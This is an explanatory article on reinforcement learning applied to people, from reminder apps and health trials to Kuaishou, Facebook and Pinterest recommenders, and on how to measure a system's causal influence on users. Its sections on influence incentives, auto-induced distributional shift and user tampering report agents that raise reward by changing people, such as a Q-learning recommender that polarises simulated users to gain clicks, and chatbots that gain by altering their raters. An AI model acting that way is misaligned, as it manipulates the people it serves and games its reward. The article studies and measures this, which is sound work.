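# Reinforcement learning on sequences of interactions with people, and how to measure its influence on them

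## What it means for a learning system to influence people

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to make a series of decisions that earns a high score. Its best-known successes are in games and robotics, but companies and health researchers also apply it to people. The program picks the next notification, video, exercise or reply, observes what the person does, and picks again. Facebook has used it to decide which push notifications to send, and clinical researchers use it to time prompts to walk more or eat less salt. The score usually depends on human behaviour, such as a click or a visit. A program can therefore raise its score either by predicting people's behaviour better or by changing it, and the recorded data can be identical in both cases.

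### A reminder app

Consider an app that decides each morning whether to remind its user to take a walk. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) sets out the standard vocabulary, in which the learning system is the agent and the user is its environment. The state is the information that describes the situation when the agent decides, such as the day of the week, the weather, and whether the user has opened the app lately. The action is to send the reminder or stay silent. The reward is a number the agent receives afterwards, say 1 if the user walks that day and 0 if not. It is a score inside the program, and the user receives nothing. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each action. The agent learns by adjusting the policy to increase its rewards.

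*Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from LowSalt4Life 2, a trial for people with high blood pressure. When a participant's phone detects that they have arrived at a grocery store or restaurant, the agent decides whether to send a notification. Its reward is 1 if the participant opens the study app within 30 minutes. The researchers wanted people to choose food with less salt, but no sensor could record that choice on the spot, so they used opening the app as a proxy.

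Most agents aim at more than the next reward. They maximise the return, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is today's reward, r₁ is tomorrow's, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. It can be read as the probability that the interaction continues after each step. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives 1/(1 − γ) as the matching rule of thumb for the horizon, the number of future steps that effectively count. With one decision a day, a γ of 0.9 means a horizon of about ten days, and a γ of 0.99 means about a hundred.

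The choice of γ can reverse a decision. Suppose a reminder raises the chance of a walk today by 20 percentage points but irritates the user, which lowers the chance by 5 points on each of the next six days. At γ = 0 the agent counts only today's effect, so the value of sending the reminder is +0.20 walks. The value falls to about +0.15 at γ = 0.5, about −0.01 at γ = 0.9 and −0.10 at γ = 1. The LowSalt4Life 2 agent is a contextual bandit, an agent with a horizon of one step, so it ignores delayed effects. Gonzalez and colleagues expect most delayed effects in phone-based health programmes to come from habituation and burden, but they note that methods with longer horizons typically need a lot of data.

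Many agents compare actions by estimating Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. In a small problem, these estimates fit in a table. For example, five yes-or-no facts about the user make 32 states, so two actions require 64 entries. Facebook's system for notifying people who manage pages, however, described each state with hundreds of features. Even a hundred yes-or-no features have about 10³⁰ combinations, so nearly every state the agent meets is new. A deep neural network therefore replaces the table. It takes the features as input and computes an estimate for each action through layers of adjustable weights. Because all states share those weights, experience with one user on one day also shifts the estimates for similar users and days. Training moves each estimate towards the reward that followed plus γ times the best estimate for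 the next state, and the objective is the same as with the table.

### Why people are an unusual environment

Much of reinforcement learning was developed using simulators. In a simulator, the researcher controls the process that generates the data and can produce millions of trials at almost no cost, a position Rawat (2026) calls "simulator omnipotence" in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. For example, one agent trained entirely in simulation, and its makers then deployed the policy without further learning. It beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo.

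With a person, the agent sees only a fraction of what matters. It may know the weather and the time of day but not that the user slept badly or had already planned a walk. This setting is called a partially observable Markov decision process, in which what happens next depends on a hidden state that the agent observes only partially or with noise. Even a missing response is hard to interpret, because it can mean that the person has disengaged, as *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out.

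People also change as the agent acts on them, unlike a racing simulator, which responds to the thousandth lap as it did to the first. A reminder may become less effective with repetition and recover after a pause. Li, Mintz and colleagues (2025) build their algorithm around this pattern in *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*. What a person learns can also make the reward misleading. A LowSalt4Life 2 participant who has formed the habit of choosing low-salt food may stop opening the app, so the agent's reward falls even though the programme has worked.

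One person's data is a poor guide to how another will respond. An agent can learn faster by pooling everyone's data, but its policy may then fit an average user rather than each individual. Learning from each person alone is slow. The LowSalt4Life 2 team expected two to four decision points per participant per week and scheduled the first policy update after two months, when each participant would have supplied perhaps 16 to 32 decisions. Each decision also affects a person, who may be burdened by a badly timed message or delete the app and supply no more data.

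### Influence as a difference between two outcomes

Statisticians define the effect of an action by comparing two outcomes for the same person. For one user on one day, let Y(1) be what the user does if the reminder goes out and Y(0) what the same user does if it does not, with 1 for a walk and 0 for none. The influence of the reminder is

Y(1) − Y(0).

The effect of a reminder to walk is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the outcome with the reminder and Y(0) is the outcome without it, each coded as 1 if the user walks and 0 if not. The effect is 1 if the reminder causes a walk that would not otherwise have happened, 0 if it makes no difference, and −1 if it prevents a walk that would have happened. Y(1) and Y(0) are called potential outcomes, and the one that does not happen is the counterfactual.

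Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate the definition with two imaginary heart patients who both receive a transplant. Zeus dies within five days but would have lived without the transplant, so it had an effect on him. Hera survives and would have survived anyway, so it had no effect on her, although an observer who saw only that she had the operation and lived might well credit the operation.

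No record can directly show whether a reminder changed what a user did. The user either gets Tuesday's reminder or does not, so the record can contain only one of the two outcomes. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Sending the reminder on Tuesday and withholding it on Wednesday reveals its effect only if the response does not depend on the day and the first trial does not affect the second. Both assumptions are plausible for a light switch but poor for a person who gets bored, forms habits or remembers yesterday's message.

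Researchers can estimate the average of Y(1) − Y(0) across people. If chance alone decides who gets the message, the difference in average outcomes between those who get it and those who don't estimates this quantity. The randomised tests described in a later section rely on this. The average for people of a given kind is called the message's uplift, or treatment effect, for that kind of person. An uplift of zero can mean that the message changes nobody, or that it prompts as many people as it puts off.

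### Two users

Suppose the app can message only one of two users each day. User A is a committed walker who ignores reminders. User B rarely walks but sometimes responds.

| | Acts without a message | Acts with a message | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| User B | 20% | 40% | 20 points |

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the person it messages then takes a walk. Over a hundred days, messaging A earns about 90 and messaging B about 40, so the agent will learn to message A, and its success rate will look excellent. But the two users together will take about 110 walks in that period, the same number as if the app had sent nothing. Messaging B would have raised the total to about 130. Even then, the reward would be twice the number of walks the messages caused, because 20 of B's 40 walks would have happened anyway.

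The problem is which outcomes the reward counts. If it also counts what people do when the agent doesn't message them, the agent can compare Q(send) with Q(drop). Looking one day ahead, the difference is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 for A and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 for B, so a small penalty for each message sent is enough to keep the agent from messaging A. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes a change of this kind at Facebook. The company had filtered notifications by the predicted chance of a click or other interaction, which missed their incremental value. It switched to a deep network that estimated Q for sending and for dropping each candidate notification, with a penalty for sending. The new system sent a notification only if the difference was large enough. How well this works depends on how accurate both estimates are. An agent that has always messaged people like A has no evidence about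 what they do without a message, and Facebook's system kept some random exploration in its choices.

Many real people resemble user A. Sawant, Namballa and colleagues (2018), in *Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits for Causal Marketing*, describe how a model that optimises observed purchases may show even more app advertisements to a customer who already buys many mobile apps. They also cite a 2015 estimate by Sharma and colleagues that Amazon's recommendations caused only about a quarter of the clicks usually attributed to them.

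The people least likely to act have the most room to change, but they are not necessarily the best people to message, because a message may not persuade them. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) studied reminders to more than 53,000 college students to renew their financial aid applications. In one year, reminding everyone raised early filing by an average of 6.4 percentage points, from a baseline of 37%. Targeting students with a low predicted chance of renewing was detrimental, and targeting those in the middle worked best. The paper estimates that reminding half the students, chosen by its preferred rule, would achieve about 75% of the benefit of reminding them all, compared with about 50% for a random half.

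Uplift is a difference between two uncertain quantities, so estimates of it are noisy, especially when effects are small. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) reviews evidence that ranking people by predicted outcome can then work better than ranking them by estimated effect, provided that outcomes and effects rise together. A and B don't meet this condition, because their outcomes and effects run in opposite directions. Even when ranking by predicted outcome picks the right people, the success rate among them does not measure how much difference the messages made.

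### Compared with what?

The effect of a cause, in Holland's words, is "always relative to another cause", so a statement about a system's influence is incomplete until it names the alternative. Suppose a policy messages user B every day, and B acts 40% of the time. The policy's influence has a different correct value for each alternative. It is 20 points relative to sending no messages, under which B would act 20% of the time. It is 10 points relative to tossing a coin each morning to decide whether to send the message, under which B would act 30% of the time. It is only 4 points relative to last year's policy, which sent the same message on four days out of five and under which B acted 36% of the time.

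The influence a trial measures depends on what it compares the system with. LowSalt4Life 2 first compares the app alone with the app plus notifications, which are sent with 80% probability whenever a participant arrives at a shop or restaurant. After two months, it splits the group receiving notifications and moves half of it to the learned policy. The first comparison measures the effect of adding notifications to the app, and the second measures the effect of using a learned policy to send them. Facebook tested its new agent against a previous system that also sent notifications. The new agent significantly improved activity, but the test didn't measure how much either system changed people compared with sending no notifications. Even a "no message" comparison can be ambiguous, because the customers whom Sawant and colleagues held out of their experiment may still have seen Amazon's usual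 marketing.

When an agent acts many times, defining its influence often requires comparing whole policies. *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that visits to a site usually result from a sequence of notifications rather than a single one. Influence in that case is the difference between what people do over weeks or months under one policy and what they would have done under another.

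A system can predict people's behavior accurately whether or not it influences them. Suppose an app correctly forecasts a 90% chance that A will walk after a message and a 40% chance that B will. If the message changes only B's chance of walking, the app influences only B, though both forecasts are accurate. A forecast can also help make itself true. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a video site that predicts a visitor will like a video and so displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. The paper divides a model's error after deployment into its error on people as they were before and the change in error caused by deployment's effect on them. A system can therefore reduce its error by learning to predict people better, which lowers the first part, or by steering them, which lowers the second.

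User B shows how a system's forecasts can become more accurate only because the system influences the user. While the app is silent, the forecast "B will not walk today" is wrong one day in five. Suppose a new version makes the same forecast but pesters B so much that B gives up walking altogether, so the forecast is never wrong. The whole improvement comes from steering B, but someone who looked only at the accuracy figures would think the system had come to know B better. B may also have stopped wanting to walk, which would be a change in preferences as well as behaviour.

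## Choosing the state, actions, reward and time horizon

Before training begins, designers choose what an agent records about each person, what it may do, which outcome it scores, and how much later outcomes count. These choices heavily affect whether the agent learns to predict people or to steer them. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, describe them for Oralytics, a study of phone messages that encourage people to brush their teeth. Twice a day, an hour before the user's usual brushing time, the agent sends a message or stays silent. Its state includes the time of day, whether it is a weekend, and how the user brushed the day before. Its reward is how many seconds the user then brushes. Mistakes in these choices are hard to fix during a registered clinical trial, because changing the algorithm would endanger the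 trial's validity.

### State and actions

A policy can respond only to what the state contains. The Oralytics agent would have to treat someone who skipped brushing yesterday the same as someone who never skips if its state didn't include yesterday's brushing. Including more history allows finer distinctions but takes more data to learn from. Some information also arrives too late to use, so Trella and colleagues advise designers to choose features that will reliably be available at each decision.

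A large platform can record much more. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Its state holds the user's age, gender and location, statistics on past behaviour, and the user's response to the videos in the last three requests. Even this state leaves out the reasons for people's behaviour. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives the example of two students who click the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicks because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends appear in the photographs. Their states are identical, but Alice is more likely to click an article about national politics next.

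The set of actions limits what the agent can do with this information. In the Kuaishou system, other models predict how likely the user is to like each video, comment on it, watch it for a long time and so on. The agent sets eight weights, each between 0 and 4, that combine these predictions into a ranking, and the user receives the top six videos. The agent can favour videos the user is likely to comment on over videos the user is likely to watch for a long time, but it cannot single out one video to promote.

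When the number of actions is limited, each decision affects later ones. Suppose an app may send two messages a week. Sending one on Monday leaves one fewer for Saturday, when it might do more good. The agent can take this into account only if its state records how many messages remain and its horizon reaches Saturday. With a horizon of one step, it would use both messages on the first two occasions when sending looked better than not sending.

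### Reward

Clicks are convenient to reward because they are plentiful and immediate. Cai and colleagues wanted people to come back to the app, so they rewarded short gaps between visits. That signal arrives hours or days later, depends on events outside the app, and is strongest for heavy users, who return soon whatever they see. The researchers trained separate policies for heavy and light users and divided each gap by a predicted gap, which reduces the credit for visits that were likely anyway. The reward still doesn't measure influence, because the prediction is based on people who were already using the recommender. Return visits alone gave too sparse a signal, so the researchers also added watch time and interactions to the training objective.

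In health programmes, the reward can be closer to what the designers want. The 2026 review *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* lists a lower probability of relapse, sustained abstinence and better engagement as possible rewards. These rewards can favour different policies, because a person who recovers may use the app less.

Ratings have another weakness, which matters for chatbots that learn from users' feedback. People usually rate an interaction afterwards, so the rating reflects any change the interaction made to their views. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent maximising such retrospective judgements can gain by changing the person making them.

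### Horizon

A contextual bandit counts only the immediate reward, while full reinforcement learning also counts the discounted value of possible later rewards. Cai and colleagues needed the longer horizon because users return only after a whole session of recommendations. They set the discount factor γ to 1 between requests within a session and to 0.95 between sessions, which gives a horizon of about 20 sessions. If they had used 0.95 at every request, a return visit 50 requests after the first would have been discounted to about 8% of its value when choosing the first recommendation.

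In a simulator built from user logs, the average gap between visits was 2.001 days with a basic version of the agent at γ = 0, and 1.961 days at γ = 0.9. A randomized test on the live app then compared the complete agent with an older method of tuning the ranking weights. After 100 days, the agent's users opened the app 0.45% more often, and daily active users were 0.2% higher. The test compared two whole methods, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the longer horizon.

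### A two-step example

Suppose an agent chooses whether a site shows a user item X or item Y, once today and once tomorrow, and earns a reward of 1 for each click. The user clicks X with probability 0.6 whenever it appears. The user clicks Y with probability 0.5 at first, but seeing Y once raises that probability to 0.8.

| Today, tomorrow | Expected return | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
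| X, X | 0.6 + 0.6γ | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.14 |
| X, Y | 0.6 + 0.5γ | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| Y, X | 0.5 + 0.6γ | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.04 |
| Y, Y | 0.5 + 0.8γ | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.22 |

A one-step agent shows X today because X gets 0.6 clicks and Y gets 0.5. It shows X again tomorrow because the user has still not seen Y. A two-step agent compares whole sequences. Starting with Y loses 0.1 clicks today and gains 0.2 tomorrow, so the agent starts with Y when 0.2γ exceeds 0.1, that is, when γ is above 0.5. If the interaction continued indefinitely, the gain would repeat every day from tomorrow, and the agent would start with Y when γ was above one third.

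The reward has no term for taste. The agent chooses Y only because showing Y changes the user, who then clicks more. If the click rate on Y stayed at 0.5, X would be the better choice at every value of γ.

We can't tell from the numbers whether the change is good for the user, because Y could be science lectures or gambling videos. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, where the influence can seem desirable or objectionable depending on the story attached to the same mathematics.

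### The influence incentive

An objective has an influence incentive when changing the person raises the agent's reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to look for one before training. The designer draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. If a path runs from the agent's decision through the person's opinions to the reward, the objective may have an incentive to change those opinions. In the two-step example, the path runs from showing Y, through the user's liking for Y, to tomorrow's click. The diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is. The path exists even at γ = 0.1, but showing Y is the better choice only when γ is above 0.5.

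Carroll and colleagues' test does depend on the numbers. They find an incentive if every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would under a policy that does nothing. The two-step objective meets this condition when γ is above 0.5. Below 0.5, the best policy shows X twice and doesn't change the user's liking for Y.

A shorter horizon removes this incentive but can create another. Suppose the site can also show clickbait. The user clicks it with probability 0.7 today, but showing it lowers the click rate on everything to 0.4 tomorrow. A one-step agent would show the clickbait rather than X, while an agent with γ above 0.5 would show X, because 0.6 + 0.6γ is then more than 0.7 + 0.4γ. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove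 every influence incentive.

A one-step agent can also favour Y by accident. Suppose its state does not record whether a user has seen Y, and it sometimes shows items at random to explore. Its estimate for Y then averages over first-time viewers, who click 50% of the time, and repeat viewers, who click 80%. Once repeat viewers make up more than a third of the audience for Y, the average exceeds 60% and the agent switches to Y for everyone.

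### Auto-induced distributional shift

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how such effects can enter training unnoticed. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's input data that the algorithm itself causes. A recommender can cause one by changing what its users like, or by driving some users away and attracting others. Either change can make clicks easier to predict.

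The researchers first tested agents with γ = 0 in a simple game. Cooperating lowered an agent's score by 0.5 points immediately and raised it by 1 point in the next round, so an agent that counted only the current round should never have cooperated. With ordinary training, the agents learned not to cooperate. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often cooperated. Agents that happened to cooperate could collect the later points and so survive the selection, which partly restored the longer time horizon that γ = 0 had removed.

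Q-learning, which updates the estimates Q(s, a) from experience, also led to cooperation without population-based training. With γ = 0, the agent mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, although only from starting conditions the researchers had chosen. It usually repeated its previous move, so cooperation tended to coincide with the reward for having cooperated a round earlier. The one-step agent that switches to Y makes a similar error.

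The researchers also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network learned to predict which article each user would click. Whenever it showed a type of user an article at the top of the page, those users became more interested in the topic, and their loyalty to the site changed according to how much the article interested them. Across 20 trials, population-based training made the network more accurate. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and made their interests change more overall. The network was scored on predictive accuracy either way, so changing the training method alone increased the shift.

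### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans studied an agent with a long horizon. It recommended 30 political articles to a simulated user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking each of the other two kinds. Each article from the opposing side raised the user's chance of later clicking articles from their own side, up to 75%.

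The researchers trained a Q-learning agent on five such users with different leanings. With left-wing users, it recommended centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the sequence, which revealed the user's politics. It then recommended mostly right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked but which polarised them. In the second half, it recommended left-wing articles and got more clicks because of the polarisation. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist user, whom it could not usefully polarise, it recommended articles close to the user's initial preferences.

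Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. They define a policy as exploiting tampering if its recommendation in some state differs from the one the same training would have produced had recommendations been unable to change preferences. The two-step agent meets this definition when it switches to Y.

An obvious objection is that the researchers designed these users to be shifted. Krueger and colleagues say that the shift in their news site happens "by construction". Kasirzadeh and Evans based their polarisation rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation, but they greatly simplified it, and nothing else influenced their users' opinions. Even under these conditions, a crude policy that recommended ten articles at random and then kept to the most-clicked source earned about as much reward as tampering. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because repeated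 training still converged on tampering even though a comparable alternative existed.

The simulations are good evidence that standard algorithms can learn to increase reward by changing people, if a way to do so exists and the data reveal it, but they don't show how changeable real people are. An algorithm also needs enough data to tell which sequence is better. In the two-step example with γ = 1, showing Y twice gets 1.3 clicks and showing X twice gets 1.2. A randomised comparison would need about 700 users per sequence for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A large platform can reach that many in moments, while a health study may never recruit them.

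### Two current recommenders

Kuaishou's newer recommender generates the identifier of the video to show, so its actions are much less restricted than the eight ranking weights. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2025) describes a reward based on watch time. The system compares the time a user spent on a video with the same user's record for videos of similar length, so that long videos don't score higher merely because they are long. Videos in the top quarter of a training batch by this measure get +1, a "dislike" gets −1, and everything else gets 0.

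The team compared this direct feedback with a separate reward model whose score combines several recommendation goals. The table gives each version's change relative to the previous system, OneRec-V1.

| | Reward model | Direct user feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Watch time, main app | +0.537% | +0.610% |
| Watch time, Kuaishou Lite | +0.503% | +0.172% |
| Time in app, main app | +0.269% | +0.299% |
| Time in app, Kuaishou Lite | +0.163% | +0.213% |
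| Comments, main app | +15.5% | +0.9% |

Both versions also used a new network design, so only the difference between the columns reflects the choice of reward. Direct feedback raised watch time slightly more on the main app but less on Kuaishou Lite. The choice of reward affected commenting, which the watch-time reward does not include, far more than it affected watch time. In a separate test that sent every request to OneRec-V2, views of "cold-start" videos, which have little viewing history, fell by 44.7% on the main app and 36.7% on Lite.

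OneRec-V2 scores each video separately, so its horizon is in effect one video, and the team acknowledges that the system does not directly optimise long-term value. But it keeps learning from people's responses to its own recommendations, so it could come to favour content that has changed its audience, as the one-step agent came to favour Y. The team did not test whether this happens.

Pinterest has tried to reward longer-term outcomes without using full reinforcement learning. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) starts from an ideal objective, the discounted sum of a user's future return visits to the site. These visits are too sparse and delayed to learn from directly, so the researchers looked for earlier behaviour that predicts them. Saving images and exploring related ones in depth predicted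 later activity. Light browsing across many categories also seemed to predict it, but the relationship turned negative once the researchers adjusted for how much each person had seen.

They then built rewards from these findings. One counts saves, downloads and screenshots later in the same session, giving more weight to those that happen sooner. In a randomised test, the version based on downloads and screenshots raised sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36% and weekly active users by 0.1%. Another reward lowers the score of images that people are likely to open and leave almost immediately. A one-second cut-off for everyone improved overall results, but retention trended down among less frequent users. The researchers shortened the cut-off to half a second for those users, and the trend became positive for both groups.

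Pinterest's ranking model learns to predict these later events by ordinary supervised learning and adds the predictions to each image's score. The score therefore depends on what people are predicted to do several steps later, even though the model does not estimate the value of future states. A system described as "supervised" or "a bandit" can still have a long time horizon, because its designers can build one into the reward.

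Another reward doubles the weight of training examples in which someone engages with an image unlike their established interests. In the test, the share of weekly users active in at least two areas of interest rose by 0.18%. The engagement figures would be the same whether those users found something they already wanted or acquired a new taste.

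## Learning a policy from human data

Once designers have chosen the state, actions, reward and horizon, the agent needs examples of how people respond. Researchers can fit a human model, a program that imitates people's choices, and train the agent against it. They can also train the agent offline, on a fixed set of recorded interactions, or let it learn live from people's responses to its own actions.

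| | Human model | Offline | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Fit a model to people's choices, freeze it, train the agent against it, test on new people | Collect records, train the agent on them, test on new people | Act, observe the response, update the policy, repeat |
| Data needed | Choices made in varied conditions | States, actions and rewards from varied behaviour | New responses to the agent's own actions |
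| Main failure | The agent's policy relies on errors in the model | The agent overvalues actions missing from the records | Learning is slow, and real people receive the bad actions |
| How it shows | Results with people fall short of simulated results | Value estimates are unstable, or the policy does worse than the one that produced the records | The policy is still erratic, or has barely changed, when the study ends |

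### Training against a human model

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, 2022) took the first route to find a popular way of sharing out money. Four people play an investment game. In each round, one of them receives 10 coins, and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins depending on the game. Each player puts some coins into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and the agent decides how to divide it. The players play ten rounds with the agent and ten with a rival rule, then vote for the one they want to play under again. The agent's reward is the number of votes it wins.

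The researchers first fitted a model of human players to records from roughly 4,000 pilot participants. The model is a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier rounds. It takes in every player's coins, contributions and payouts, and gives a probability for each amount a player might contribute next. The researchers tuned it on the choices of 384 other people. They predicted votes with a simple formula in which a simulated player tends to favour whichever rule paid more relative to the player's starting coins. They then trained the agent on about 10 million simulated games. Live training on that scale would have taken tens of millions of participants.

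Finally, they tested the agent on new people. The first three experiments had 4,776 participants. A fourth compared the agent with human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 per vote.

| Rival | How it divides the fund | Votes for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 66.2% of 776 |
| Libertarian | Each player gets back 1.6 times their own contribution | 60.8% of 740 |
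| Liberal egalitarian | By the fraction of their coins each player contributed | 54.5% of 1,744 |
| Agent trained on "rational" players | Mostly to the poorer players | 57.2% of 736 |
| Human referees | By their own judgement | 62.4% of 244 |

The agent learned a policy close to the liberal egalitarian rule, so a poor player who contributed everything did well. It added a penalty, returning almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. The agent lost its advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule in the most unequal games, where it won 47.4% of the votes.

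In the "rational" comparison, the researchers tested whether the human data were needed by training a second agent with simulated players who had learned to maximise their own winnings, instead of with the human model. That agent paid mainly the three poorer players, who outnumbered the richer one. With real people, the richer player soon stopped contributing and the whole group earned less. When all four players started with the same number of coins, the two agents were about equally popular, so assuming rational behaviour did harm only in the unequal games.

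Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, moved to a problem in which each decision affects how much the agent can give later. A common pool starts with 200 units. In each of 40 rounds, the agent hands units to four players, who keep some and return the rest. Returned units grow by 40%, but the pool can never exceed 200, and the game ends if it runs out. The agent's reward is the total that the players keep, so it has to hand out units in a way that persuades players to replenish the pool. The researchers fitted their model of human players to 537 games and trained an agent that could remember earlier rounds. The final dataset covers 4,952 participants.

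In the first test, 40 groups of four played under each policy. Equal sharing usually led to collapse, because players could return nothing and still receive their share. Proportional sharing gave each player a share in proportion to what they had just returned, so a player who returned nothing even once received nothing from then on. Often only one contributor remained, and no proportional game reached the end with all four players active. The agent's players kept about 150% more than players under proportional sharing, the best of the fixed rules, and the amounts they kept were more equal. The agent's games lasted all 40 rounds 65% of the time, and all four players were still active in 55% of those games.

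The agent had learned to cut off players who returned nothing, typically for one to five rounds, and then bring them back with a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was full. The researchers turned this second behavior into a rule they could explain to players. The rule mixes equal and proportional sharing, with a weight of (R/200)²² on equal sharing, where R is the size of the pool. The weight is about 0.2% at 150 units, 32% at 190, and 100% at 200.

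In a second test, the simple rule matched the agent on the total and produced more equality. The model of human players had predicted this, although its training data included no games under that rule. A retrained agent later achieved a higher total than the rule but less equality, and players said they would rather play with the rule again. That preference is hard to interpret because the researchers had explained how the rule worked but told the agent's players only what the agent was meant to achieve.

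Other researchers have used human models to train an adversary that steers people's choices, and language models can stand in for a chatbot's users. Later sections cover both.

### When people adapt to the agent

A frozen human model describes how people responded when the data was collected. Robotics researchers have found that such a model's predictions can go out of date within about an hour of repeated contact.

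In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) tested a simulated self-driving car whose reward was higher when the human driver slowed down. The car planned each encounter assuming that the driver would act to earn the most points. Ten people drove alongside it with a steering wheel and pedals, and 45 others chose online whether to yield or pass. Each had 36 encounters on highways, at intersections and at roundabouts. By the last encounters, the online participants passed the car significantly more often than at first, and the drivers made significantly more progress along the road. The drivers had practised alone until they reached expert scores, so improving skill is an unlikely explanation. No comparison group faced a car that did not try to slow them, so some of the change may reflect growing comfort with traffic.

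These researchers define influence more narrowly than the difference between two outcomes. They call a robot's policy influential only if it changes the person's policy and also raises the robot's expected reward. A car that made drivers nervous without increasing its own expected reward would not count. To counter the decay, they model both the person's current strategy and how that strategy shifts in response to the robot. The robot updates its initially uncertain estimates of both during the interactions. In one study with 11 people and a drone and another with 20 drivers, robots using this approach maintained their influence over more than 25 interactions better than robots using earlier methods.

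A robot can keep its influence over people by being hard to predict, but they trust it less. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian et al., 2026), 30 people drove in a simulator while a robot car tried to merge in front of them, 20 times under each of three controllers. The first controller behaved transparently, and drivers increasingly took advantage of it by refusing to let it in. The second behaved unpredictably, and drivers kept yielding. Median trust was 5 out of 7 for the transparent car and 2 for the unpredictable one. The third was transparent until its success rate over the last five merges fell below 60% or the driver seemed to expect it to give way, when it became unpredictable. Drivers yielded to it about as much as to the second, and their median trust was 3. All three controllers plan with a hand-written human model, so the study is evidence of how people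 adapt rather than what a learning agent would discover.

An agent's influence does not always fade as people get used to it. In a final experiment on the common pool, Koster and colleagues had groups play three games in a row. The total that players kept rose from the first game to the third under the agent and fell under proportional sharing. This result probably differs from the driving studies because players earned more when they went along with the agent, while a driver who yields to the car loses points.

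Robots can also influence people in order to predict them. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson et al., 2026) describes a planner that steers a person towards situations where different goals lead to different actions. Someone making pancakes and someone making muffins both begin by mixing batter, so the robot learns little about which one a person is making until the steps differ. The method assumes that the person's goal stays the same, so it does not account for the possibility that the steering changes it.

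### Learning offline from records

In offline learning, the agent learns Q(s, a) directly from records of what happened after each action, without a model that simulates people. Q-learning can do better than the people in those records by joining parts of different interactions, which researchers call stitching. An agent that only imitated those people could not reliably outperform them.

In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) studied learning from human data in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players cook and deliver soup. When a player's partner is nearer the delivery counter, the team would do better if the partner plated the soup. In one recorded game, a player picks up a plate by mistake and puts it down on a counter. In another, a player notices a plate nearby, picks it up and delivers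 a soup. No player in the recorded games passes a plate to a partner on purpose.

The update rule combines information from the two games. Suppose that putting the plate down in the first game leads to the state "plate beside the partner", and that this state leads to a return of 1 in the second game. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, the estimated value of putting the plate down becomes 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, even though doing so earned nothing in the first game. The agent has learned a way to influence its partner that no recorded player attempted.

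Joining the two games is valid only if the partner would react to the plate the same way in both. The player in the second game may have already decided to serve the soup and would have fetched a plate from anywhere. The records do not contain that intention, so the agent would wrongly attribute the serving to the nearby plate. A trial that placed plates at random would remove this error, but more records of the same kind would not.

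For the first experiment, the researchers recorded 20 games between pairs of people, each 1,200 steps long. They added five games in which one player, without the partner's knowledge, earned a small bonus for moving ingredients to counters. They then changed the reward, for example by doubling it when the human partner delivered the soup, and recalculated the rewards in the old records. Ten people played with the agents, in 30 games of 400 steps for each method and kitchen layout. The offline agent earned more on average than agents that imitated the records and an agent trained with simulated partners. In one game, it left a plate near its partner, who dropped an onion and served the soup. The researchers confirmed that this sequence was not in the data.

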